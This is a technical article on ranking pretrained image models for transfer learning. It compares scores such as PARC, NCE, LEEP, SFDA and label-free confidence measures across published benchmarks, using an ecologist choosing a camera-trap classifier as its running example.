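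More generally, if a of the N pairs share a label and b don't, the highest possible score is √(3ab/(N² − 1)). For 500 photographs divided equally between two classes, this is 0.87. It falls to 0.52 for ten classes and 0.15 for a hundred, so a PARC score of 0.15 could be the maximum on one dataset and poor on another. The limit is the same for every checkpoint tested on the same photographs, so it doesn't affect the ecologist's choice.

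Nili and colleagues warn against using Spearman correlation to compare models when some predict tied distances and others don't, because it can favour a crude model with ties over the correct one. They recommend a version of Kendall's tau instead. PARC doesn't have this problem, because it compares every checkpoint with the same tied labels. Kendall's tau would rank the checkpoints in the same order as Spearman correlation.

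The ties also make the score easy to interpret. Let A be the probability that a random pair with different labels is farther apart than a random pair with the same label. Then

PARC = highest possible score × (2A − 1).

In the example, every pair with different labels is farther apart than every pair with the same label, so A is 1. With random labels, A would average one half and PARC 0, however few photographs there were. This is an advantage over NCE in small samples, and it fits Bai and colleagues' results. When they varied the sample from 100 to 2,000 images, PARC's performance stayed fairly steady, while NCE and LEEP improved with more images.

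PARC can also underrate a checkpoint, because it uses the overall distance between photographs, while a new final layer can pick out the few features that matter. Suppose the task is to tell adults from juveniles, and a checkpoint's features place an adult deer, a juvenile deer, an adult fox and a juvenile fox at the corners of a long, thin rectangle. The long side separates the species and the short side separates the ages. The two closest pairs, deer with deer and fox with fox, differ in age, as do the two farthest pairs, on the diagonals. The two pairs of the same age lie in between, so A is one half and PARC is 0. Yet a final layer could classify all four correctly, because a straight line separates the adults from the juveniles.

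### The benchmark of 168 transfers

To test the scores on varied checkpoints, Bolya and colleagues trained four architectures (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) on each of eight datasets: two of pets, two of birds, CIFAR-10, Caltech-101, ImageNet and VOC2007 (everyday scenes). The first six also served as targets. They did not transfer any checkpoint to the dataset it was trained on, so each target had 28 candidates, for a total of 168 transfers.

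They fully fine-tuned every candidate on all the training data, tuning the training settings for each combination of architecture and target. They computed each score from only 500 of the training images. For each target, they correlated the scores with fine-tuned accuracy across the 28 candidates, then averaged the correlations over the six targets. They repeated this with five different samples of images.

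The comparison included three simple baselines. The first adds the number of layers to the logarithm of the number of source and target images, without using the images themselves. The second measures how often the nearest-neighbour baseline predicts an image's label correctly. The third trains a logistic classifier, equivalent to a new final layer, on half of the images and tests it on the other half.

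The table gives mean Pearson correlations times 100. Blank cells are combinations that don't apply or that the comparison left out.

| Score | Unadjusted | 32 features | Depth added | 32 features and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | 2.1 | | 28.3 | |
| LEEP | 10.8 | | 26.8 | |
| H-score | −5.4 | 55.9 | 25.6 | 65.1 |
| Depth and data size | 51.0 | | | |
| RSA with a ResNet-50 | 57.3 | 64.9 | 65.7 | 68.8 |
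| Nearest neighbour | 60.8 | 58.7 | 68.0 | 67.8 |
| Logistic classifier | 61.9 | 58.3 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| PARC | 53.0 | 59.3 | 67.3 | 70.3 |

Without adjustments, PARC did worse than both baselines that use the images, and only two points better than the one that doesn't. Shortening the features to 32 numbers raised PARC's result from 53.0 to 59.3. Bolya and colleagues suggest this helps because architectures produce feature lists of very different lengths (AlexNet's has 4,096 numbers), which makes their scores hard to compare. The same step raised H-score's result by more than 60 points. PARC came first only after Bolya and colleagues also took network depth into account.

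The code page for the benchmark, *PARC for Scalable Diverse Model Selection* (Bolya, Mittapalli and Hoffman, 2021), provides the image samples and a short program that reproduces the results of 70.3 for PARC and 68.0 for nearest neighbour. The code has no well-supported way to score new data, so the ecologist would have to adapt it.

### How much of the win belongs to PARC

Bolya and colleagues used the number of layers as a rough measure of how much a network can still learn, and added it to each score:

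adjusted score = (score − mean) / standard deviation + layers/50

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the candidates for one target. A ResNet-50 gains 1 and a ResNet-18 gains 0.36, so a ResNet-18 ranks above a ResNet-50 only if its original score is more than 0.64 standard deviations higher.

Depth raised PARC from 59.3 to 70.3 points and the logistic classifier from 61.9 to 69.2. The effect varied widely between targets.

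| Target | PARC, 32 features | PARC, 32 features and depth | Logistic classifier and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 68.6 | 78.3 | 80.2 |
| Oxford Pets | 68.2 | 66.9 | 74.6 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 49.8 | 76.3 | 74.0 |
| NA Birds | 48.8 | 77.2 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.5 | 45.1 | 41.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 70.0 | 78.0 | 70.4 |

Most of PARC's gain from adding network depth to its score came from the two bird datasets, where its correlation rose by more than 26 points. Bolya and colleagues explain that telling apart hundreds of kinds of North American birds takes a network with high learning capacity. Adding depth in effect assumes that the new task is hard. It made the ranking worse on CIFAR-10, which is so easy that almost any of the networks does well after fine-tuning.

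PARC's final lead over the logistic classifier averages 1.1 points, but the difference ranges from −7.7 on Oxford Pets to +7.6 on Caltech-101. Six datasets are too few to establish a lead this small. The lead also depends on choices made on the benchmark itself. PARC with depth drops to 65.5 when it uses 256 features instead of 32. The supplement by Bolya and colleagues also tests a second way of adding depth, which gives depth more weight by first rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. With this method, PARC gets 60.8 and the logistic classifier 64.6, while NCE rises to 48.2. They preferred the first formula because it worked best for all the competitive scores and had no setting to tune.

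So the benchmark is good evidence for combining depth with some measure of feature quality, but it gives little reason to choose PARC as that measure. PARC does have practical advantages. It was about seven times as fast as the logistic classifier on 500 images, but the number of image pairs it compares grows with the square of the number of images, and by 5,000 images the classifier is faster. PARC also extends easily to tasks where an image has more than one label.

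The scores were even closer when judged only by their top-ranked checkpoint. With the adjustments, PARC's first choice had on average 99.3 per cent of the best candidate's accuracy, compared with 99.6 for nearest neighbour, 99.5 for the logistic classifier and 98.8 for NCE. LEEP also reached 99.6 per cent, despite its low correlation. Without the adjustments, LEEP's figure was only 93.2 per cent and NCE's was 95.8. The comparison leaves out the rule based on depth and data size, so it doesn't show how much of this improvement could have come from depth alone.

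LEEP's first choice was good, but the rest of its list was weaker. The average accuracy of its top three was 92.8 per cent of the best, compared with 98.4 per cent for PARC. The difference would matter to the ecologist if the top-ranked network were too slow for her camera traps and she had to move down the list.

### Why NCE does well when the targets vary

NCE ranks targets for a fixed checkpoint much better than it ranks checkpoints for a fixed target. Bolya and colleagues also varied the architecture and the source dataset separately. The table gives the unadjusted results.

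| Score | Architecture and source data vary | Only architecture varies | Only source data vary | Only target varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | 2.1 | 21.1 | 5.8 | 78.5 |
| LEEP | 10.8 | 8.0 | 20.7 | 67.6 |
| RSA with a ResNet-50 | 57.3 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 30.6 |
| Depth and data size | 51.0 | 61.3 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 60.8 | 67.4 | 67.0 | 79.0 |
| Logistic classifier | 61.9 | 68.7 | 68.3 | 81.0 |

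As in the early tests of LEEP, the number of classes probably explains much of NCE's success when only the target varies. The targets range from ten classes in CIFAR-10 to several hundred in NA Birds. Targets with more classes are generally harder, and NCE tends to be lower for them.

When the target is fixed, the number of *old* classes becomes a source of error instead. On Oxford Pets (37 breeds), a checkpoint trained on CIFAR-10 has too few old classes to get a high score. One trained on NA Birds has more old classes than the sample has images, so its score may be close to 0 by accident. In line with this, NCE and LEEP both improved considerably when Bolya and colleagues used more than 500 images.

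The rule based on depth and data size, by contrast, does well when the architecture varies and poorly when only the source data vary, so nearly all of its success comes from depth. The formula makes this likely because a ResNet-50 has 42 more layers than an AlexNet, while a thousandfold increase in the number of images adds at most 7 to the score.

### Larger pools and object detection

Bolya and colleagues then added a seventh target, VOC2007, and 33 checkpoints from public collections, most of them object detectors or self-supervised networks. This gave 65 checkpoints and 423 transfers. With depth added and the features shortened, PARC's mean correlation was 52.0, compared with 51.4 for nearest neighbour and 50.6 for RSA. These differences are about as large as the variation between samples of images. The logistic classifier, which came closest to PARC on the first benchmark, wasn't tested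 because it couldn't handle several labels per image without changes.

The lower correlations show that the first benchmark was easier than choosing from a public collection. The depth correction may also have suited the new pool less well. Bolya and colleagues kept the divisor of 50 although some of the new networks had 101 layers, so a ResNet-101 gained 2.02, a full standard deviation more than a ResNet-50. It is doubtful that the second 50 layers are worth as much as the first 50.

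Later scores have overtaken PARC on the original benchmark, at least when depth is left out. Bai and colleagues measured 67.8 for SFDA, against 59.3 for PARC with shortened features. SFDA first finds the directions in feature space that best separate the classes, which PARC fails to do in the rectangle example. That can't fully explain SFDA's lead, because LogME, which fits a linear model to the features, got only 55.1. Bai and colleagues' own method, Fennec, reached 68.1 without labels for the new target, but it needs estimates of how well the same checkpoints transfer to earlier labelled tasks.

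They also built a new benchmark with 105 checkpoints and more than 60 architectures. On this benchmark, PARC's correlation was 83.3, slightly below H-score's 85.0 and TransRate's 86.4. TransRate had scored −6.5 on the first benchmark. Both benchmarks used image classifiers, so this 93-point change suggests that neither result is a good guide to a third pool of models. On medical images, Claßen and colleagues found that PARC and six other scores all agreed poorly with the ranking of the fine-tuned models.

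PARC can also be used for tasks other than classification if each image's labels can be turned into a list of numbers. For object detection, Bolya and colleagues listed each class's share of the area inside an image's marked boxes. They scored six detectors and fine-tuned each on VOC2007. PARC's correlation with detection performance was 92.2, compared with 89.7 for nearest neighbour and 96.3 for RSA, which required 12 hours of training.

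These correlations are high, but they come from only six transfers to one target. Two of the detectors were trained on street scenes and four on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs whose classes include all 20 in VOC2007. A score that only ranked the COCO detectors above the other two might therefore have a high correlation. PARC's result also varied considerably with the choice of images, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points over the five samples.

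## What happens when the labels are taken away from NCE and PARC

PARC uses labels in only two of its six steps, and NCE uses them only to fill in a table of counts. The ecologist has no labels, but a natural substitute is a model's predictions. Each checkpoint already predicts an animal for every photograph, and if most of these predictions are right, a score based on them might be close to the score based on true labels.

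Suppose a model labels photographs from two equally common classes and gets one in ten wrong, at random. Two photographs from the same class get matching labels if both labels are right or both are wrong, which happens 82 per cent of the time. Two photographs from different classes get matching labels 18 per cent of the time. The expected PARC score is therefore its true value multiplied by the difference, 0.64. This factor is the same for every checkpoint, so with enough photographs the ranking stays the same.

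Models tend to fail on particular photographs, such as dark or blurred ones, rather than at random. If a checkpoint's features group the dark photographs together, they will match the wrong labels. This problem is worst when each checkpoint generates its own labels, because the labels and the features then come from the same network.

There seems to be no published test of NCE or PARC with pseudo-labels. *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* (Talks, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) reviews LEEP, N-LEEP, LogME, H-score and several similar scores, and concludes that they "all require target domain labels". The claims below about NCE, cross-entropy and PARC are therefore derived from their formulas and haven't been confirmed by experiment.

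### NCE becomes zero

NCE needs a person to supply the labels y in its formula. The checkpoint generates the other labels, z, which Nguyen and colleagues call "dummy labels". Because it uses these generated labels, NCE is easy to mistake for a label-free score.

If the ecologist uses the checkpoint's top class for y as well as z, every photograph in the "deer" group has the label "deer", so every share P(y | z) is 1 and every logarithm is 0. NCE is therefore 0 for all twenty of her checkpoints, however accurate they are, so it can't rank them.

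LEEP uses the full probabilities, so it doesn't always tie, but the result isn't much better. It reaches its maximum of 0 when a checkpoint is completely certain of every answer. It also reaches 0 when the top class is the same for every photograph, however uncertain the checkpoint is, so a checkpoint that classifies every photograph as a deer would tie for first place. This happens because there is only one pseudo-label, which makes every entry in LEEP's table 1, and the products for each photograph then add up to 1.

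### Cross-entropy becomes confidence or entropy

If NCE is read as "negative cross-entropy", it refers to a different calculation, the average log-probability of the true class. There are two obvious ways to do this calculation without labels.

One way to replace the missing labels is to treat the checkpoint's top class as the true label. The score is then the average logarithm of the probability the checkpoint gives that class. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.67 for deer, 0.24 for fox and 0.09 for badger, it is −0.41, the same as if a person had labelled the photograph as a deer.

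The other is to count every class in proportion to its probability. This gives the sum of p log p, which is the negative of the entropy, or −0.83 for the same photograph. The two versions can rank predictions differently. Probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 have a higher top value than 0.60, 0.40 and 0, but they also have a higher entropy.

If a checkpoint is calibrated on the new data, its average entropy equals its expected cross-entropy with the true labels. Calibrated here means that, of all the photographs given those three probabilities, 67 per cent are deer, 24 per cent foxes and 9 per cent badgers. A checkpoint that isn't calibrated can be confident and wrong throughout and still get an excellent score. Label-free negative cross-entropy is therefore a confidence score and has to be judged as one.

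### PARC rewards a model for agreeing with itself

When the checkpoint's own top classes are used as labels, PARC measures whether photographs that the checkpoint puts in the same class also have similar features. They usually will, since the final layer computes the classes from those features.

Suppose the ecologist has photos of a deer and a fox taken by day, and of another deer and another fox taken at night. A checkpoint's features mostly reflect the light, and it classifies both daytime animals as "deer" and both night-time animals as "fox".

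| Pair | Feature distance | Same predicted class? | Same species? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day deer, day fox | 0.1 | yes | no |
| Night deer, night fox | 0.2 | yes | no |
| Day deer, night deer | 0.9 | no | yes |
| Day deer, night fox | 1.0 | no | no |
| Day fox, night deer | 1.1 | no | no |
| Day fox, night fox | 1.2 | no | yes |

With the predicted classes as labels, PARC is 0.83, the highest possible value for four photographs in two equal classes. With the true species as labels, it is −0.41. The checkpoint classifies only half of the animals correctly, which cannot be detected from the label-free score.

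The scores also stop being comparable, because PARC's maximum is no longer the same for every checkpoint. It is higher for a checkpoint that spreads its predictions evenly over two classes than for one that spreads them evenly over ten, which gives the first checkpoint an advantage. Dividing each score by its maximum would fix this. But if all the predictions fall in one class, every label distance is 0 and the correlation is undefined, because its formula divides by zero.

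The checkpoints' own labels have a further problem if the ecologist wants to sort animals by age. None of her checkpoints has a class for "juvenile", and a score computed from their pseudo-labels doesn't take into account that she wants to sort by age. A colleague sorting the same photographs by species would get the same ranking, even if a different checkpoint were best for that.

### Labels from another model, or from clusters

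She could instead use one set of labels from an outside model for all twenty checkpoints. This removes the automatic tie in NCE and gives PARC the same maximum for every checkpoint. The scores then measure agreement with the outside model.

Using an outside model's predictions as labels can rank a checkpoint that repeats that model's mistakes above one that is always right. Suppose there are two equally common species, and the outside model is right about 80 per cent of the animals in each. A checkpoint that makes all the same mistakes gets an NCE of 0. A checkpoint that is always right gets −0.50, because its classes don't predict the outside model's errors. Taking the labels from a vote among several models helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

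The results for RSA also suggest caution. Bolya and colleagues found that RSA's success depended heavily on the architecture of its second network, even though that network had been trained on true target labels.

Clustering can replace the missing labels without a second classifier. *A Closer Look at Novel Class Discovery from the Labeled Set* (2022) does this for another score, "transfer leakage", which measures how much a model's outputs differ between classes. The label-free version replaces the true classes with groups found by k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each point in the group with the nearest centre. The score is meant to help people decide whether to use an older dataset's labels when they look for new classes in unlabelled data, which is a different choice from the ecologist's.

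In *Using Representation Expressiveness and Learnability to Evaluate Self-Supervised Learning Methods*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing PARC with cluster labels. They clustered each checkpoint's features with k-means and measured how often a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly predicted an image's cluster. Like PARC, this score is higher when images with the same label have similar features, but its labels come from the features themselves.

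Across 28 self-supervised checkpoints, the score had a Kendall's tau of 0.44 with the ImageNet accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier that used true labels. The score is therefore somewhat useful, but a checkpoint can do well on it by discarding information, since every prediction is correct when there is only one cluster.

Lu and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the features' intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. Dimension alone had a tau of only 0.09, but the sum of the two, after rescaling, reached 0.75. On seven other datasets the sum averaged 0.70, compared with 0.71 for ranking the checkpoints by their ImageNet accuracy. So cluster labels can be useful, at least with a second term that penalises features for being too simple, which PARC lacks.

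### Using pseudo-labels without trusting them

A method can also treat pseudo-labels as guesses and test them. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* does this for chest X-rays, using labelled source data. The method sorts the target images by the checkpoint's predicted probability of pneumonia and divides them into groups. It labels a whole group "healthy", trains a small classifier to separate the group from known pneumonia cases, and tests the classifier on held-out source images. Then it labels the same group "pneumonia" and trains a classifier to separate it from known healthy cases.

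The first classifier will do much better than the second if the group really is almost all healthy, but the two will do about equally well if the group is mixed. A checkpoint scores highly when each of its groups consists almost entirely of one class, so confidence alone isn't enough for a high score.

The new score ranked six checkpoints well, but so did their accuracy on held-out source images. Each checkpoint had a small classifier trained on source labels, and ranking by source accuracy gave Spearman correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829 for three different source hospitals. The new score gave 0.943 for all three.

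The paper argues that its score is most useful when source labels are scarce. With 100 held-out images from the third source, the score's average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for source accuracy. But the experiment reduced only the held-out set. The new score could still use that source's full training set of about 3,800 labelled images to test its guesses, and a hospital with only 100 labels would not have such a training set.

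### A label-free version of Task2Vec

The best evidence that pseudo-labels can replace true ones comes from *Task2Vec* (2019), which works quite differently from NCE and PARC. It describes a dataset as a list of numbers, which it uses to choose a checkpoint. To get these numbers, it trains a new final layer on a standard network, called the probe, and measures how sensitive the probe's output is to changes in each of its weights. If two datasets depend on the same weights, the method treats them as similar, and a checkpoint trained on one should suit the other.

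Wallace, Wu and Hariharan (2021), in *Can We Characterize Tasks Without Labels or Features?*, replaced the true labels with an existing classifier's full output probabilities, known as soft pseudo-labels. They tested this method, PseudoTask, on 50 species-classification tasks, 25 from a collection of bird photographs and 25 from iNaturalist. For each task, they used it to choose among 49 networks trained on the other tasks.

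The table shows how much higher the chosen network's error was than the best candidate's, as an average percentage of the best candidate's error.

| Method | Target labels | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | yes | 8.8% |
| Task2Vec | yes | 8.9% |
| PseudoTask, classifier trained on scenes | no | 10.0% |
| PseudoTask, classifier trained on ImageNet | no | 20.4% |
| LEEP | yes | 20.8% |
| Similarity of average features | no | 39.2% |
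| Random choice | no | 59.5% |

Task2Vec did almost as well without the labels, but only when the pseudo-labels came from a classifier trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and forests. This is strange, because those pseudo-labels can hardly have been good substitutes for the names of species. Wallace and colleagues measured the match between pseudo-labels and true classes on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier trained on ImageNet matched better than the scene classifier, but still scored only 0.05.

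The pseudo-labels work here even though they aren't correct. They probably describe what kind of photographs the dataset contains, which was enough on these tasks to find a checkpoint trained on similar photographs. Hard pseudo-labels, which keep only the top class, did far worse. This is a bad sign for NCE and PARC, which would normally use hard labels.

The species tasks may have been easy to match, since a network trained on frogs or similar animals is a natural choice for photographs of frogs. Wallace and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which the networks had to recognise birds' breast patterns instead of their species. PseudoTask's choices had 9.3 per cent more error than the best candidate, compared with 12.6 per cent both for Task2Vec with true labels and for a random choice. This suggests that the type of photograph can matter more than the exact task. But even a random choice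 added little error, so there was little to gain from choosing well.

PseudoTask also requires the ecologist to have samples of the data each checkpoint was trained on, because it compares her photographs with that data. If two checkpoints were trained on the same dataset, the method can't rank one above the other.

### How far the weights move

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, use pseudo-labels for training and then look at the network's weights. Their aim is to predict how many errors a classifier will make on new data:

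1. Label the new images with the classifier's own top classes.
2. Take a fresh copy of the pretrained network from which the classifier was made, and train it on these pseudo-labels.
3. Train another fresh copy on the same number of labelled source images.
4. Measure the Euclidean distance between the weights of the two copies. A larger distance predicts more errors.

If the new images resemble the old ones, both copies should learn much the same thing. As the two sets of images become less similar, the pseudo-labels let the first copy recover less of what the classifier learned, and the two copies differ more.

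The distance predicted error well on CIFAR-100 images with 18 kinds of damage, such as blur and snow, at five levels of severity. Averaged over three networks, it explained 97.2 per cent of the variation in error across the damaged datasets, compared with 93.9 per cent for ATC, the best of the rival methods. It was also better at predicting very high errors, which confidence tends to underestimate. On a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it explained 60.3 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent for ATC.

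Using true labels in step 2 made the method much worse. This makes sense, because the first copy then learns nothing from the classifier under test, and the distance depends only on the two datasets. This is the only method here in which the pseudo-labels provide information that true labels can't.

The distance needs a fair amount of data. On CIFAR-100 it explained 94.2 per cent of the variation with 1,000 images but 46.6 per cent with 100. The ecologist's ten thousand photographs would be plenty. The distance also tends to overestimate errors when only the proportions of the classes have changed, for example if her forest has more deer.

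But Yu and colleagues compared datasets for one network at a time. Choosing among checkpoints requires comparing distances across networks whose weights differ in number and scale. *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) adapted the method for this purpose. The adapted version labels each target image with the checkpoint's top predicted class, trains the checkpoint on those labels for two epochs (passes through the data), and measures how far the weights move. The score is minus the distance, so the checkpoint whose weights move least ranks highest.

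They also use a different measure of distance, the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into another, like moving earth between piles. For two equally long lists of weights, it is calculated by sorting both lists and averaging the gaps between numbers in the same position. Unlike Euclidean distance, this average doesn't automatically grow with the size of the network. But it misses changes that only reorder the weights. If training turned weights of 1 and 2 into 2 and 1, the sorted lists would be identical and the distance would be 0.

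The change in the starting point matters more. In Projection Norm, a fresh network has to learn the pseudo-labels, while here the network already produces them. If it gives its top classes a probability of nearly 1, the training loss is nearly 0 and training barely changes the weights. By this reasoning, which the paper doesn't test, the score should partly measure confidence, and a checkpoint that labels every animal a deer with complete certainty should rank first. Yu and colleagues found that the errors of Projection Norm were almost unrelated to those of confidence scores, but there is no reason to assume the same holds here.

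Something similar happens in practice with other label-free scores. Talks and colleagues rank models that outline cells and their parts in microscope images by how stable their outputs are under small disturbances. Models that labelled the whole image as background or as foreground looked very stable. Some models that had trained on their own predictions for the new data consistently outlined the wrong structures. On the dataset with the worst cases, Kendall's tau was 0.21, compared with 0.64 or more on three others.

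### The weight-movement benchmark, recalculated

Kazemi and colleagues tested their score on eleven architectures, including four ResNets and three DenseNets. They took versions trained on five source datasets and fine-tuned them on up to eleven targets. The table gives each score's average weighted Kendall's tau with fine-tuned accuracy. The other three methods use target labels, although ETran uses them for only part of its score.

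Some printed averages don't match the results for individual targets in the same paper. Where the printed and recalculated averages differ by more than 0.001, the recalculated one follows in brackets.

| Source dataset | ETran | SFDA | LogME | Weight movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.562 | 0.501 | 0.534 (0.522) | 0.458 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.143 | 0.292 (0.288) | 0.261 (0.270) | 0.327 (0.309) |
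| Caltech-101 | 0.245 | 0.211 (0.323) | 0.214 | 0.251 (0.304) |
| Caltech-256 | 0.425 | 0.322 | 0.385 (0.374) | 0.358 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.326 | 0.514 (0.500) | 0.395 (0.391) | 0.283 (0.302) |

In the printed averages, weight movement does best for two of the five sources, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101. For Caltech-101, however, SFDA's ten printed results average 0.323, not the printed 0.211, which puts SFDA ahead. Weight movement's average also rises, but only to 0.304, when Caltech-101 is excluded as a target for networks already trained on it, as it is for the other scores. The mistake in SFDA's figures could be in one of the individual results instead of the average, and only the raw data could show which.

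The remaining win is on CIFAR-100, where the lead over SFDA is 0.021. Weight movement's results for single targets in that row range from −0.074 to 0.771, so a lead this small means very little.

Even so, I think the score did decently, since it matched two label-based scores without using any labels. Its recalculated average over all five sources is 0.35, the same as LogME's and slightly above ETran's 0.34, though below SFDA's 0.39. With ImageNet as the source, its correlation was positive on every target, with a minimum of 0.283, while LogME, ETran and SFDA each had a negative correlation on at least one target.

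The claim that it is more robust to the choice of source data is harder to accept. The networks ranked in each row of the table share one source dataset, whereas the networks the ecologist downloads would have been trained on many. With Flowers-102 as the source, the score's correlation was 0.921 on Caltech-101 and −0.222 on Pets.

Kazemi and colleagues also tested about ten self-supervised networks, and weight movement ranked first for two of the five sources. These networks have no classes to make pseudo-labels from. Applying the paper's formula to them directly would mean treating each feature as a class, and it is unclear what such labels would mean.

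### Does a two-epoch test favour a two-epoch score?

The paper's headline result is for head training, which trains only a new final layer. Here weight movement had the highest average tau over the five sources, at 0.387, compared with 0.374 for SFDA, 0.316 for LogME and 0.315 for ETran. The paper describes the 0.013 lead over SFDA as a 3.5 per cent improvement. Weight movement came first for three sources and behind SFDA for the other two. The paper gives no results for individual targets in this test, so these averages can't be checked in the same way.

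The "true" accuracies in the test come from only two epochs of training, the same length as the training used to compute the score. They therefore depend on how quickly a network learns as well as the accuracy it can eventually reach. A score based on the first two epochs could reflect learning speed, while SFDA and LogME are meant to predict the final accuracy.

The pattern fits this suspicion. When two-epoch head training replaces full fine-tuning, the average for weight movement rises from 0.35 to 0.39, while the recalculated averages of all three competing scores fall. But the comparison changes both the length of training and the part of the network that is trained. It also isn't clear that the short test should help weight movement, since a network that learns fast may also move its weights further, which the score would count against it. Recomputing the correlations after training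 the final layers until they stop improving would show whether the suspicion is right.

In practice the ecologist would do that anyway, since training a final layer takes little compute once she has labels. The score requires two epochs of training the whole network, which took between 278 and 425 seconds per dataset, so scoring twenty checkpoints might take her around two hours. The benchmark includes no other label-free score, so it can't show whether she would learn any more from this one than from the confidence of the predictions she already has.

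## The case for reading a model's own predictions

When the ecologist runs a checkpoint on her ten thousand photographs, she gets a probability for every class for each photograph. Several scores are computed from these probabilities alone. They assume that a checkpoint suited to the photographs will be confident about each one and will use all of its classes across the whole set.

A model's confidence can help predict its accuracy because training pushes the features of different classes apart. A picture of a deer that looks like those in the training set usually gets a probability close to 1. If the picture is dark or blurred, its features often fall between classes and the model splits the probability among them, so confidence and accuracy tend to drop together.

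The spread of predictions across classes matters because unfamiliar images tend to bunch together in feature space, and the classifier then puts most of them in a few classes. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, call the evenness of this spread dispersity. They ran four ImageNet networks on 95 damaged copies of the ImageNet validation images, with 19 kinds of damage at five strengths. For each network and copy, they counted the images in each predicted class and computed the entropy of the counts. Across the 95 copies, this entropy had a Spearman correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, even though it doesn't use the network's confidence.

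### From average confidence to the nuclear norm

The table defines the main scores for n target images and k classes. Energy uses the raw numbers from before softmax.

| Score | How to compute it | Labelled source data |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | mean probability of the top class | no |
| Negative entropy | mean of Σ p log p | no |
| Energy | mean of log Σ exp(raw number) | no |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | share of images with confidence above a threshold | yes |
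| Difference of confidences (DoC) | source accuracy, minus the drop in average confidence from source to target | yes |
| Class entropy | entropy of the average prediction | no |
| Information maximisation | class entropy minus average entropy | no |
| Nuclear norm score | sum of the singular values of the prediction matrix, divided by √(min(n, k) × n) | no |

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced ATC. Suppose a checkpoint is right on 90 per cent of its labelled source images. ATC sets a threshold so that the checkpoint's confidence exceeds it on 90 per cent of those images. If confidence exceeds that threshold on 70 per cent of the ecologist's photographs, the predicted accuracy is 70 per cent. Now suppose the average confidence is 95 per cent on the source images and 80 per cent on her photographs. DoC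 subtracts this 15-point drop from the source accuracy and predicts 75 per cent.

The nuclear norm score uses a matrix of the model's predicted probabilities, with one row per photograph and one column per class. It adds up the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions, and divides by the largest possible total to keep the score between 0 and 1. If every row is the same, only one singular value is above zero. Predictions that cover many classes give many nonzero singular values, which raises the total. Confident predictions raise it too, because a row of 1 and 0 is longer than a row of 0.5 and 0.5.

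Suppose three checkpoints, A, B and C, each classify four photographs as deer or fox. A gives deer a probability of 1 for all four photographs. B gives deer a probability of 1 for two of them and fox a probability of 1 for the other two. C gives each class a probability of 0.5 for every photograph.

| Checkpoint | Average confidence | Average entropy | Class entropy | Information maximisation | Nuclear norm score |
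|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all deer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| B, two of each | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| C, undecided | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.5 |

A's matrix has four 1s in the deer column and four 0s in the fox column, so its only non-zero singular value is √4, or 2. The largest possible total is √(2 × 4), or 2.83, so A scores 0.71. B's matrix has two 1s in each column, in different rows. Its singular values are both √2, which add up to the maximum of 2.83.

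Confidence and entropy can't distinguish A from B, and class entropy can't distinguish B from C, but information maximisation and the nuclear norm score both rank B first. The nuclear norm score also penalises certainty about a single class more heavily as the number of classes, k, grows. A checkpoint like A scores 1/√k, which is 0.32 with ten classes and 0.07 with 182.

### Ranking models on thirteen test sets

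In 2025, Deng and colleagues tested these scores on the ecologist's problem, with many models and one unlabelled dataset at a time. They used three groups of test sets:

- For ImageNet, they ranked 180 classifiers from a public collection and 90 vision-language models, which they used without further training. The six test sets contain newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), sketches, artistic renditions, objects photographed under controlled conditions, heavily blurred images, and especially difficult photographs (ImageNet-A).
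- For CIFAR-10, they trained 65 networks of different architectures. Two of the four test sets are new collections of similar images, one adds images from ImageNet, and one has heavy artificial noise.
- The third group, labelled WILDS after a benchmark of real-world shifts, has three test sets. Camelyon17 asks whether a tissue slide shows a tumour (45 models), iWildCam has 182 classes of camera-trap photographs (66 models), and DomainNet changes the style of the images.

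All of these tests concern direct accuracy or, for some of the WILDS tasks, macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally. The results therefore apply if the ecologist wants to sort animals by species, but not if she wants to sort them by age.

The comparison also includes four related scores. MaNo converts the model's raw outputs to probabilities in a different way and measures how concentrated they are. CTD measures how far the predicted class counts are from equal, and COT does something similar with the full probabilities. SoftmaxCorr measures how often the model divides its probability between two classes, and compares the predicted class proportions with an outside estimate.

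The table gives mean Spearman correlations. The average of the three group means appears in brackets after the printed overall mean where the two differ by more than 0.001.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | WILDS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.290 | 0.442 | 0.398 | 0.416 (0.377) |
| Class entropy | 0.485 | 0.836 | 0.266 | 0.529 |
| Negative entropy | 0.665 | 0.553 | 0.523 | 0.580 |
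| Average confidence | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.567 | 0.656 |
| MaNo | 0.801 | 0.623 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
| Information maximisation | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.421 | 0.677 |
| DoC | 0.935 | 0.753 | 0.547 | 0.746 |
| ATC | 0.942 | 0.788 | 0.551 | 0.760 |
| CTD | 0.647 | 0.907 | 0.761 | 0.781 (0.772) |
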